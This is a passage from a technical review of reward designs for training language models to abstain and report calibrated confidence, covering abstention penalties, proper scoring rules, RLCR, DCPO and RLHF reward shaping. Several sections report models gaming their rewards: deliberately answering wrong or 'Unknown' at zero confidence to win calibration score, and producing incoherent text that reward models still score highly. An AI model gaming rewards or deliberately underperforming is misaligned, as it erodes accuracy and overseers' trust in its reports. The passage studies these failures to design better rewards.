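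Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But they judge the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is equivalent to deducting 1 point per error. If each error lost 3 points, the model trained with 0.5 for abstaining would score higher. They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model had gotten wrong in all 256 attempts before training. This slightly worsened the average result, which they attribute to the model's knowledge changing during training while the list of questions stayed fixed.

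Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and vary the penalty for a wrong answer instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, using penalties from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. The effect was weaker for the larger Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

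Large penalties can also make training fail. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything and earned 0, even though the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when scored with a penalty of 20. That model had nearly failed in the same way, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300. Early in training, a model makes so many errors that abstaining earns more than answering. If every response in a group then abstains, the rewards are all equal and training has nothing to reinforce. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) refers to the same danger. High thresholds may therefore be hard to teach even when the reward has no cap.

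Two attempts to train one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states had little success. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the stated penalty between 0 and 10 during training on mathematics. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 for models trained separately. It did slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, which suggests that the changing penalty acted mostly as noise.

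Wu and colleagues sampled thresholds uniformly between 0% and 100%, stated them in the prompt, and applied the matching penalties. Their model hardly responded to the threshold and abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. The penalties may explain this. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows so fast as the threshold t approaches 100% that its average over all thresholds is infinite, so a model that ignored the threshold would do best to abstain unless it was certain.

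### What one threshold leaves out

A reward with a single threshold trains a model to tell whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the model should answer whether it is 55% or 99% sure. The reward is the same function of the answer in both cases, so it gives no incentive to learn the difference between them.

Damani and colleagues tested how much such training improves calibration. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This model doesn't normally state its confidence, so they then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence as a number. Its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 after correctness-only training. AUROC on HotpotQA improved from 0.50 to 0.61. Learning when to abstain thus improved the model's stated confidence somewhat,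 but the model was still badly overconfident. Damani and colleagues add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them.

Training for a single threshold can still be better when the penalty for errors is known in advance. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models on mathematics with one that stated its confidence and abstained when that confidence was below the appropriate threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but models trained for a specific penalty scored higher when errors were penalized.

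### Averaging over thresholds

A reward can train a model to express the whole range of confidence by combining many thresholds. In Wu and colleagues' method, the model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and the reward is computed as if the model were serving users with every possible threshold t. Users whose threshold is at or below q get the answer, and the others get an abstention. To keep the rewards bounded, Wu and colleagues assign 1 to a right answer, −1 to a wrong one and 2t − 1 to an abstention, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

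Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share q of the users gets the answer, and the abstentions contribute

∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = q − q².

The average reward is therefore

- for a right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
- for a wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q².

Subtracting the Brier score from the correctness-only reward gives an expected reward of p² − (q − p)², where p is the true chance of being right and q is the reported confidence. The best report is therefore q = p.

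A misreport hurts only the users whose thresholds lie between the reported confidence and the model's actual accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time but reports 90%, those users' losses add up to 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap.

Tan and colleagues prove that a broad class of non-negative weightings of the thresholds produces a proper score, and that the score is strictly proper if every threshold has positive weight. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the three-valued reward, which becomes the correctness-only reward when that threshold is zero. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1 but leaves out the most extreme ones. This gives a rescaled log score with a clamped report, plus a bonus for right answers. Reports beyond the clamp all earn the same reward because the weighting leaves out the thresholds there.

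A strictly proper reward need not be bounded. Tan and colleagues average the original penalties, t/(1 − t), over evenly spread thresholds and get a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This reward is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1.

Suppose a designer limits each of those penalties to 9. For every user with a threshold above 90%, answering is now worthwhile once the chance of being right exceeds 90%. A model that is 92% sure does best to answer all of these users, which it can do only by reporting 100%. This distorts reports in the same way as a floor on the log score. If the designer instead leaves out thresholds above 90%, all reports above 90% receive the same reward and honesty remains optimal, as with a clamp.

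Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the averaged rewards and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Averaged reward, even weights | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Averaged reward, more weight near 0 and 1 | 36% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
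| Separate estimate from PPO's critic | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Both averaged rewards greatly reduced overconfidence while keeping accuracy at least as high as correctness-only training did. The small differences between the two mean little, because the test had only 100 problems and Wu and colleagues used a different training algorithm for each reward. The best-calibrated estimates on this test came from PPO's critic rather than from stated confidence. The critic is a second network trained to predict the reward by minimizing squared error, so its predictions also estimate the chance that an answer is right.

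The critic did less well on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with even weights and 0.82 for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues describe the even-weight model's calibration as comparable to that of much larger models, and its error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. But the even-weight model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so its average stated confidence was still around 50%.

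## Paying for right answers and honest confidence together

Wu and colleagues averaged over thresholds and got a reward equal to the correctness-only reward plus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues reached the same sum by starting with a score for confidence and asking what a designer has to add so that the model still tries to answer correctly.

### Deliberate wrong answers

A proper score determines the best confidence to report for a given answer, but not which answer to give. This doesn't matter for a weather forecaster, who can't influence the rain. A language model writes both the answer and the confidence, so it can choose an answer whose chance of being right is easy to estimate.

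Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries to answer and reports 70% confidence, its expected Brier score is −0.21. If it writes nonsense and reports 0%, it gets the highest possible score, 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the reported confidence is exactly right. Under both the Brier score and the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the model is less than certain.

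Models learn this policy quickly in training. Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness on HotpotQA, then continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its ECE was perfect. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four datasets with either the Brier score or the log score alone, and it never got more than 0.03% of the questions right.

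One remedy is to prevent the confidence reward from affecting the answer, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did by treating the answer as fixed. Damani and colleagues also tried this, applying the Brier score only to the part of the response after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62%, and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08. But AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, so the model mostly learned to state a confidence close to its average accuracy. The other remedy is to reward correct answers as well.

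### How large the correctness reward must be

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

The correctness part doesn't depend on q, so honest confidence remains optimal. We still need to find out when the sum also favors the answer most likely to be right.

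Let λ be the reward for correctness, and let s₁(q) and s₀(q) be the confidence scores for a right and a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p, the expected total is

V(p) = λp + p × s₁(p) + (1 − p) × s₀(p).

Now suppose the model finds a slightly better answer, with a chance p + d of being right, but leaves its report at p. Its expected reward changes by

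d × (λ + s₁(p) − s₀(p)).

Updating the report to p + d can only increase the reward further. So if the bracket is never negative, a better answer never earns less. If the bracket is negative at some p, a slightly better answer earns less there, because for a smooth score the gain from updating the report is proportional to d² and too small to make up the loss. The condition is therefore

λ ≥ s₀(q) − s₁(q) for every q.

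The reward for being right must be at least as large as the biggest advantage a wrong answer has over a right one at the same stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' printed proof contains several sign errors and drops λ in its last line, but the condition it states is correct.

Under the Brier score, a wrong answer given with confidence q scores (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q higher than a right answer given with the same confidence. This advantage is largest at q = 0, where it equals 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough to offset it. Under the log score, the advantage is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 at a confidence of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. It grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is enough.

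The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt, with a correctness reward of 1 in the last two columns:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| **Deliberate wrong answer** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

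With the log score and a correctness reward of 1, a model earns more on average from a deliberately wrong answer than from an honest attempt whenever the attempt is less than about 65% likely to be right. Raising the correctness reward to 2 lowers this threshold to 31%, and raising it to 5 lowers it to about 2%. With a correctness reward of 1, if two answers are each less than 27% likely to be right, the model also earns more on average from the less likely one. For example, it earns more on average from an answer that is 10% likely to be right than from one that is 20% likely.

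With the Brier score, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p², which is always more than nonsense earns. The margin is small on hard questions, at only 0.01 when the chance of success is 10%. A designer who worries about this can raise the correctness reward above the minimum.

### Whether models find the exploit

Damani and colleagues built a small prediction task to test the difference between the two scores. The model sees between zero and five past draws from five options, whose probabilities it doesn't know, and predicts the next draw. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong. If every set of probabilities is equally likely, even five identical draws justify only 60% confidence that the next will match, so under the log score the best policy is always to answer −1.

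They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples with each reward. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it answered −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every example, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was perfect. This confirms the calculation, but the prompt included the hint that the model could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would find the exploit on its own.

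The same comparison on HotpotQA produced no collapse. The log-score model answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07, while the Brier model answered 62.1% correctly, with an ECE of 0.03. However, the test would have missed some kinds of exploitation, because deliberately wrong answers earn the most reward on questions that lack a paragraph needed for the answer. Two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one such paragraph, but none of the test questions did.

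Tan and colleagues looked for exploitation by difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath), on ordinary HotpotQA, and on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Besides the log score, they tested the Brier score with double weight, for which a correctness reward of 1 is too small. In that case an honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is below zero when p is less than 50%. The cells show accuracy after training:

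| Test questions | Correctness only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + doubled Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed: easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed: medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed: hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| BigMath: easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
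| BigMath: medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| BigMath: hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath: easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath: medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath: hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs match the theory. With the doubled Brier score, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. With the log score, which has a higher threshold, it lost 68% and 90%. When the model did not attempt a question, it wrote answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

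The other results in the table fit this account less well. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on easy problems, although it could have learned to solve about half of them. This is probably because most attempts fail early in training, which also led a model in the previous section to abstain on everything. On the hard BigMath problems, the model kept trying, although it had only about a 30% chance of success and would have earned more reward on average by giving up, under either reward function. An incentive to answer wrongly is therefore dangerous but doesn't always take effect, and Tan and colleagues don't establish what determines whether it does.

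A designer might want some of this behavior, since "Unknown" is often more useful than a wrong guess. The doubled Brier score works much like the abstention rewards in the previous section, with a threshold of 50%. But a designer who wants abstention should choose the threshold deliberately rather than discover it after accuracy has dropped. The drop can also be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on most questions and gives up on the hardest.

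### Boundedness is the wrong test

Being bounded is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to be safe, although Damani and colleagues summarize their result by saying that the method works with any bounded proper score.

If a calibration score is bounded, some correctness reward is large enough to keep models from giving up, but a particular reward may still be too small. The doubled Brier score, which lies between −2 and 0, still made models give up when the correctness reward was 1. A correctness reward of 2 would prevent this.

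For the second half, Tan and colleagues prove a more general theorem. They let the whole reward depend on confidence, with f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. Suppose honest confidence is optimal. Then a better answer never earns less, whatever its chance of being right, exactly when

f(0) ≥ g(0),

where the values at 0 are the limits as confidence approaches zero. It is enough to check this one point because, under any proper reward, f never falls as confidence rises and g never rises. The gap between them is therefore smallest at zero confidence, and if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so everywhere.

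RLCR just passes the test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. The doubled Brier score fails, because a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The log score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

The unbounded reward from the previous section, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. An honest attempt earns more than 0 on average, for example 0.005 when the chance of success is 10% and 0.67 when it is 90%.

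An unlimited penalty for confident errors thus doesn't weaken the incentive to be right and, if anything, strengthens it. The log score undermines that incentive because it also places an unlimited penalty on right answers given with almost no confidence. A model can avoid this penalty by making sure its low-confidence answers are wrong.

Clamping the report removes the problem at that end if the correctness reward is large enough. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, the largest advantage of a wrong answer is ln 999, or about 6.9, so a correctness reward of that size is enough. Tan and colleagues got the same effect by scaling down the log score. Their models could not state a confidence below about 0.5%, and for that range multiplying the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, is sufficient. With this change, the log-score model that had collapsed on DeepMath solved 53.3% of the easy problems,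 as many as with the correctness-only reward.

The theorem concerns the best policy, so training with a safe reward can still go badly. On BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA, the hybrid's accuracy was within 2.5 points of the correctness-only reward's. On DeepMath it was far lower, at 33% compared with 53% on easy problems and 29% compared with 42% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of their safe rewards as largely similar, which overlooks the DeepMath result. Slow or unstable learning is a more likely explanation for that result than the model giving up on hard problems, because the loss was proportionally larger on the easy ones.

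### RLCR compared with correctness-only training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics. Each cell shows the result for the correctness-only reward, then for RLCR:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
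| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. The gains in AUROC matter as much as those in ECE because they show that the model didn't just learn to state its average accuracy for every answer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model used most of the confidence scale and gave many answers between 40% and 80%, whereas the model trained only on correctness gave nearly every answer more than 90%.

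RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its doubts, which could have produced the improvement without any change in the reward. To test this, Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instructions, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its responses became less than half as long and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward.

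RLCR also gave lower ECE than the correctness-only reward for two other models trained on HotpotQA, though the size of the improvement varied. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the correctness-only reward. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness-only reward. For each model, accuracy under the two rewards was within a point.

Calibration on unfamiliar questions was still poor in absolute terms, with an average error of more than 20 points. When the model gave several different answers to one of these questions, its confidences often added up to more than 100%, even though at most one answer could be right. On HotpotQA they added up to about 100%, as they should.

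Averages over datasets hide a misleading result on CommonsenseQA, where the correctness-only model appeared well calibrated. Its stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on every dataset, which happened to match its accuracy on this one. All the models were right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA.

One version of RLCR shows that a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is giving wrong answers on purpose. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with better-written analyses of uncertainty. This version had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. That resembles the exploit, but adding one line to the prompt, an instruction not to insert numbers into questions unrelated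 to mathematics, raised accuracy to 49.8%. The model had mostly picked up a habit of answering with numbers from its training on numerical answers.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a follow-up by largely the same group, extends the reward to several answers at once. The model lists, for example, three possible diagnoses with a confidence for each. The reward adds up the right answers but averages the Brier scores, so each right answer earns 1, while each answer's Brier score counts for only a third. This satisfies the condition above by a wide margin. The follow-up also compared the original single-answer rewards on Qwen3-8B, with mixed results. RLCR had higher accuracy than the correctness-only reward on medical diagnosis (55% versus 50%), but slightly lower accuracy on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs (17% versus 19%) and on programming (27% versus 29%).

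### Rewards that lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence

If a model could always find the best report, every strictly proper reward would produce the same confidence. But real models make mistakes, and rewards differ in which mistakes they penalize. Tan and colleagues order a family of safe rewards from lenient to harsh on overconfidence. The correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence, is at the lenient end, RLCR is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the harsh end. Rewards with an adjustable parameter k, named Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fall between these.

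The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating a true probability of 70%, calculated from their formulas:

| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

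Tan and colleagues measured bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so negative values mean overconfidence. Across three small models and four datasets, the bias generally moved away from overconfidence along this range of rewards. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident with the correctness-only reward, slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with both RLCR and the hybrid. The trend did not hold for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often broke the required format.

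These results show that the choice among safe rewards matters, but they don't quite show that a reward's leniency toward high or low reports determines whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence-1000 is slightly more lenient toward high reports than low ones, but it differs more from RLCR in the size of its penalties, which are only about 10% to 15% as large for both. The models were probably overconfident to begin with, and a weak penalty may have left them that way. One could separate the two explanations by scaling the calibration part of each reward so that the average penalties are equal.

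### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues object to any method that adds the two rewards. They argue that for an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. They assume that the more confident responses to a question are more often right. Training then raises average confidence when it makes right responses more likely, and lowers accuracy when it makes confident responses less likely.

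The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but training also changes accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 96% in its right responses and 86% in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 90%, which is 50 points too high. If training raises the share of right responses to half and leaves those two averages unchanged, overall confidence rises to 91% and accuracy to 50%, so the gap shrinks to 41 points.

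This holds in general because average confidence in right and wrong responses can differ by at most 100 points. Shifting probability from wrong responses to right ones therefore never raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy. Under the assumptions of Ma and colleagues, the two gradients never oppose each other if calibration error is the squared gap and the calculation includes the missing term.

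The two terms in RLCR's reward conflict when the model's confidence is below 50%. At a given confidence q, the Brier score for a right answer exceeds the score for a wrong one by 2q − 1, so below 50% the Brier score favors being wrong. The correctness reward adds 1 for a right answer, which raises its total advantage to 2q, and this is never negative.

With the correctness-only reward, a right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one. With RLCR, it earns 1.8 more at a stated confidence of 90% but only 0.2 more at 10%. Once a model has learned to report low confidence on hard questions, getting them right adds much less reward, unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is both accurate and honest, but not that training will reach that policy quickly, or at all.

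To avoid interference, Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which uses a marker to divide each response in two. Training adjusts the tokens before the marker, which contain the reasoning and the answer, using only correctness. It adjusts the tokens after the marker, which state the confidence, using only the linear confidence reward described earlier, whose target mixes the response's own correctness with its group's success rate. Because the calibration reward doesn't affect training on the answer tokens, the model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrong, whatever the size of the correctness reward.

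They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods. The averages over five tests were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, asked for confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only, not asked for confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 (token probabilities) |
| Correctness only, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO and RLCR reduced calibration error by almost the same amount, but DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than the correctness-only model under that model's usual prompt, but only 0.9 points less accurate when both had to output a confidence estimate. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because only RLCR had to output confidence in the first, and the correctness-only model wasn't trained to use that format in the second.

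RLCR fell short mainly on hard problems, as we would expect if low confidence weakens the incentive to be right. On MATH-500, where most problems are easy for this model, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2%. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%, a difference of fewer than three problems. RLCR also trailed in other tests. The larger Qwen3-14B averaged 64% across five tests with the correctness-only reward, 60% with RLCR and 65% with DCPO. On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen3-8B scored 32.0% with the correctness-only reward, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO.

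Noise may also contribute. RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so good reasoning earns less credit when an unlucky confidence report follows it. Ma and colleagues found that gradients fluctuated more in RLCR training than in DCPO training. They fluctuated just as noticeably in a version of DCPO that scored confidence only by whether the individual response was right, so part of the instability comes from the target and not from combining the rewards. That version had lower accuracy but better calibration (58.7%, ECE 0.138) than one that scored confidence only by the group's success rate (60.5%, ECE 0.209).

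When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence for separation with their confidence reward, which is linear and not proper. It is weaker evidence for separation with the Brier score, where Damani and colleagues got better results by combining the rewards. Their combined method, RLCR, had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, while their model that received the Brier score only after its answer had 0.08 and 0.53. But they trained that model for correctness first and confidence afterward, whereas DCPO trains both at once. Training both at once, with the Brier score applied only to the confidence tokens, would keep honest confidence optimal and show how much of DCPO's advantage comes from the separation.

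## Human-preference and rubric rewards

The rewards in the last two sections need an answer that a program can check. A program can't check much of what people ask language models for, such as advice or explanations, so developers train on a judge's score for the whole response. The judge is usually a reward model fitted to human preferences, or a language model that applies a rubric. A limit on these rewards can make the penalty for false confidence too small. But the judge may also score text higher simply for sounding confident, which would cause overconfidence with or without a limit.

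### How a reward model learns from preferences

Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, along with a record of which one people preferred. They then take a language model and replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number, the score R, for a prompt and response. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual training loss for each pair as

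−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

This is also log loss, but it scores predictions of which response people preferred, not which one is true. If people choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the confident answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. A reward model trained with an unbounded proper loss can therefore become biased toward confidence simply by fitting the data well.

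The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to all of those scores doesn't change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, minimum or maximum, and any limit on the reward is one that developers add later.

### Clipping and shaping the reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for bounding the reward. The first is that very large rewards make the target for PPO's critic vary too much, which makes the updates to the language model erratic. The second is reward hacking, in which the model finds responses that score highly without being good. Fu and colleagues found that very high scores are the least trustworthy, so they want the reward to rise quickly at first and then level off.

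The paper's own method subtracts the score of a reference response, generated by the starting model, from the score of the new response, then applies the sigmoid to the difference. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several ways of transforming the reward. Another model judged the results against the starting model, with a correction for length, so 50% means no change:

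| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | none | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | none | 0.0% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | both sides | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | ceiling only | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | both sides | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the gap to a reference | both sides | 70.8% |

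Unshaped training produced long, often incoherent text that the reward model still scored highly. Plain clipping didn't help, possibly because the clipping limits follow the average score and so rise as the model learns to exploit the reward model. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced the problem. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic to destabilize.

None of this measured whether the trained models were calibrated. Fu and colleagues tested only the reward model's calibration. Its estimated win probabilities matched actual win rates up to about 0.8 but were unreliable above that. Their experiment would also have been a poor test of stated confidence, because they removed every training example in which a response contained the word "confidence".

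The likely effect depends on what the judge can detect. Suppose first that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedged response ties with the reference, while a bold one scores 4 points above the reference if it is right and 8 below if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, the bold response averages −0.8 points, so hedging is better. When a sigmoid is applied to these score differences, the bold response averages 0.59 and the hedged one 0.50, so boldness is better because the sigmoid cuts off most of the large loss, much as limited liability caps an investor's losses.

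The opposite can also happen. Suppose the bold response scores 8 above the reference when right and 4 below it when wrong, and has a 40% chance of being right. Its expected raw score is higher than that of hedging (0.8 against 0), but its expected reward after the sigmoid is lower (0.41 against 0.50). When the gaps are this large, the sigmoid gives almost 1 for beating the reference and almost 0 for losing to it, so the model does best by maximizing its chance of beating it.

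Now suppose the judge can't tell whether the answer is right and adds one point for a confident tone. The sigmoid keeps higher scores higher, so it still rewards the confident tone, but it shrinks the one-point bonus to 0.23 for a response that otherwise ties with the reference and to 0.01 for one already 4 points ahead.

### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested for this kind of preference directly. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection for evaluating reward models, and appended a line stating a random confidence, from 7 to 10 for high and from 0 to 3 for low. They also added a prompt that asks for a confidence score and explains the scale. The table shows results for two reward models, and for the first one without the added prompt:

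| Comparison | ArmoRM | ArmoRM, no confidence prompt | Llama-3 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair: prefers the chosen response | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| Same chosen response: prefers high confidence | 97% | 61% | 97% |
| Same rejected response: prefers high confidence | 87% | 53% | 94% |
| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high: prefers rejected | 59% | 11% | 52% |

The result in the second row may be reasonable, since a good response may deserve high confidence. The result in the third row is a fault, because a judge that recognized a bad response should prefer it with low confidence, and these two nearly always preferred it with high confidence. The last row shows that the confidence line could outweigh the difference in quality that the judges otherwise detected.

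The size of the bias depends heavily on the prompt. Without the request for confidence, ArmoRM was almost neutral between high and low confidence on rejected responses, but the Llama-3 model still scored high confidence above low confidence for 87% of them. Leng and colleagues describe the pattern without the request as similar but subtler. This is true of most of the models they tested, but StableLM 2 scored low confidence higher in about 60% of cases. A rejected response isn't always wrong, since people also reject responses for their tone or length.

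A preference in the judge matters only if training passes it on to the model. Leng and colleagues used the same reward model to train Llama3-8B twice, once with ordinary PPO, where the prompts never asked for confidence, and once with PPO where a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, answered without written reasoning, the second model got 10% right and had an ECE of 0.90 and an AUROC of exactly 0.50. Those three figures are consistent only if it gave the maximum confidence for every answer.

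### Two repairs

The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model with the same preference loss on pairs that differ only in their confidence line. This teaches the model to score high confidence above low confidence after a chosen response and below it after a rejected one. The Llama-3 reward model preferred high confidence on 94% of rejected responses before retraining and 38% after. Its accuracy on the original pairs barely changed.

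The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response, and compares that score r with a running average a of recent scores. With a stated confidence s between 0 and 1, the reward is

r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5).

A response one point above average therefore earns *a* + 2 at 100% confidence, *a* + 1 at 50% and *a* at 0%. A response one point below average earns *a* − 2, *a* − 1 and *a* at the same confidence levels, so higher confidence raises the reward only when the response is better than average.

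Neither PPO-C nor PPO-M ensures that a model gets the highest reward by reporting its true confidence. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best report is 1 if the model expects to score above average and 0 otherwise. PPO-M trains the judge on which side of the confidence scale to favor, but the numbers within each side are random, so the judge doesn't learn whether 7 or 10 is the better report. Both methods also measure quality by preference, so a well-written falsehood can still get a higher reward when stated with high confidence.

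Leng and colleagues tested both repairs on six datasets, with direct answers and with chain of thought. The averages of their ECE results are:

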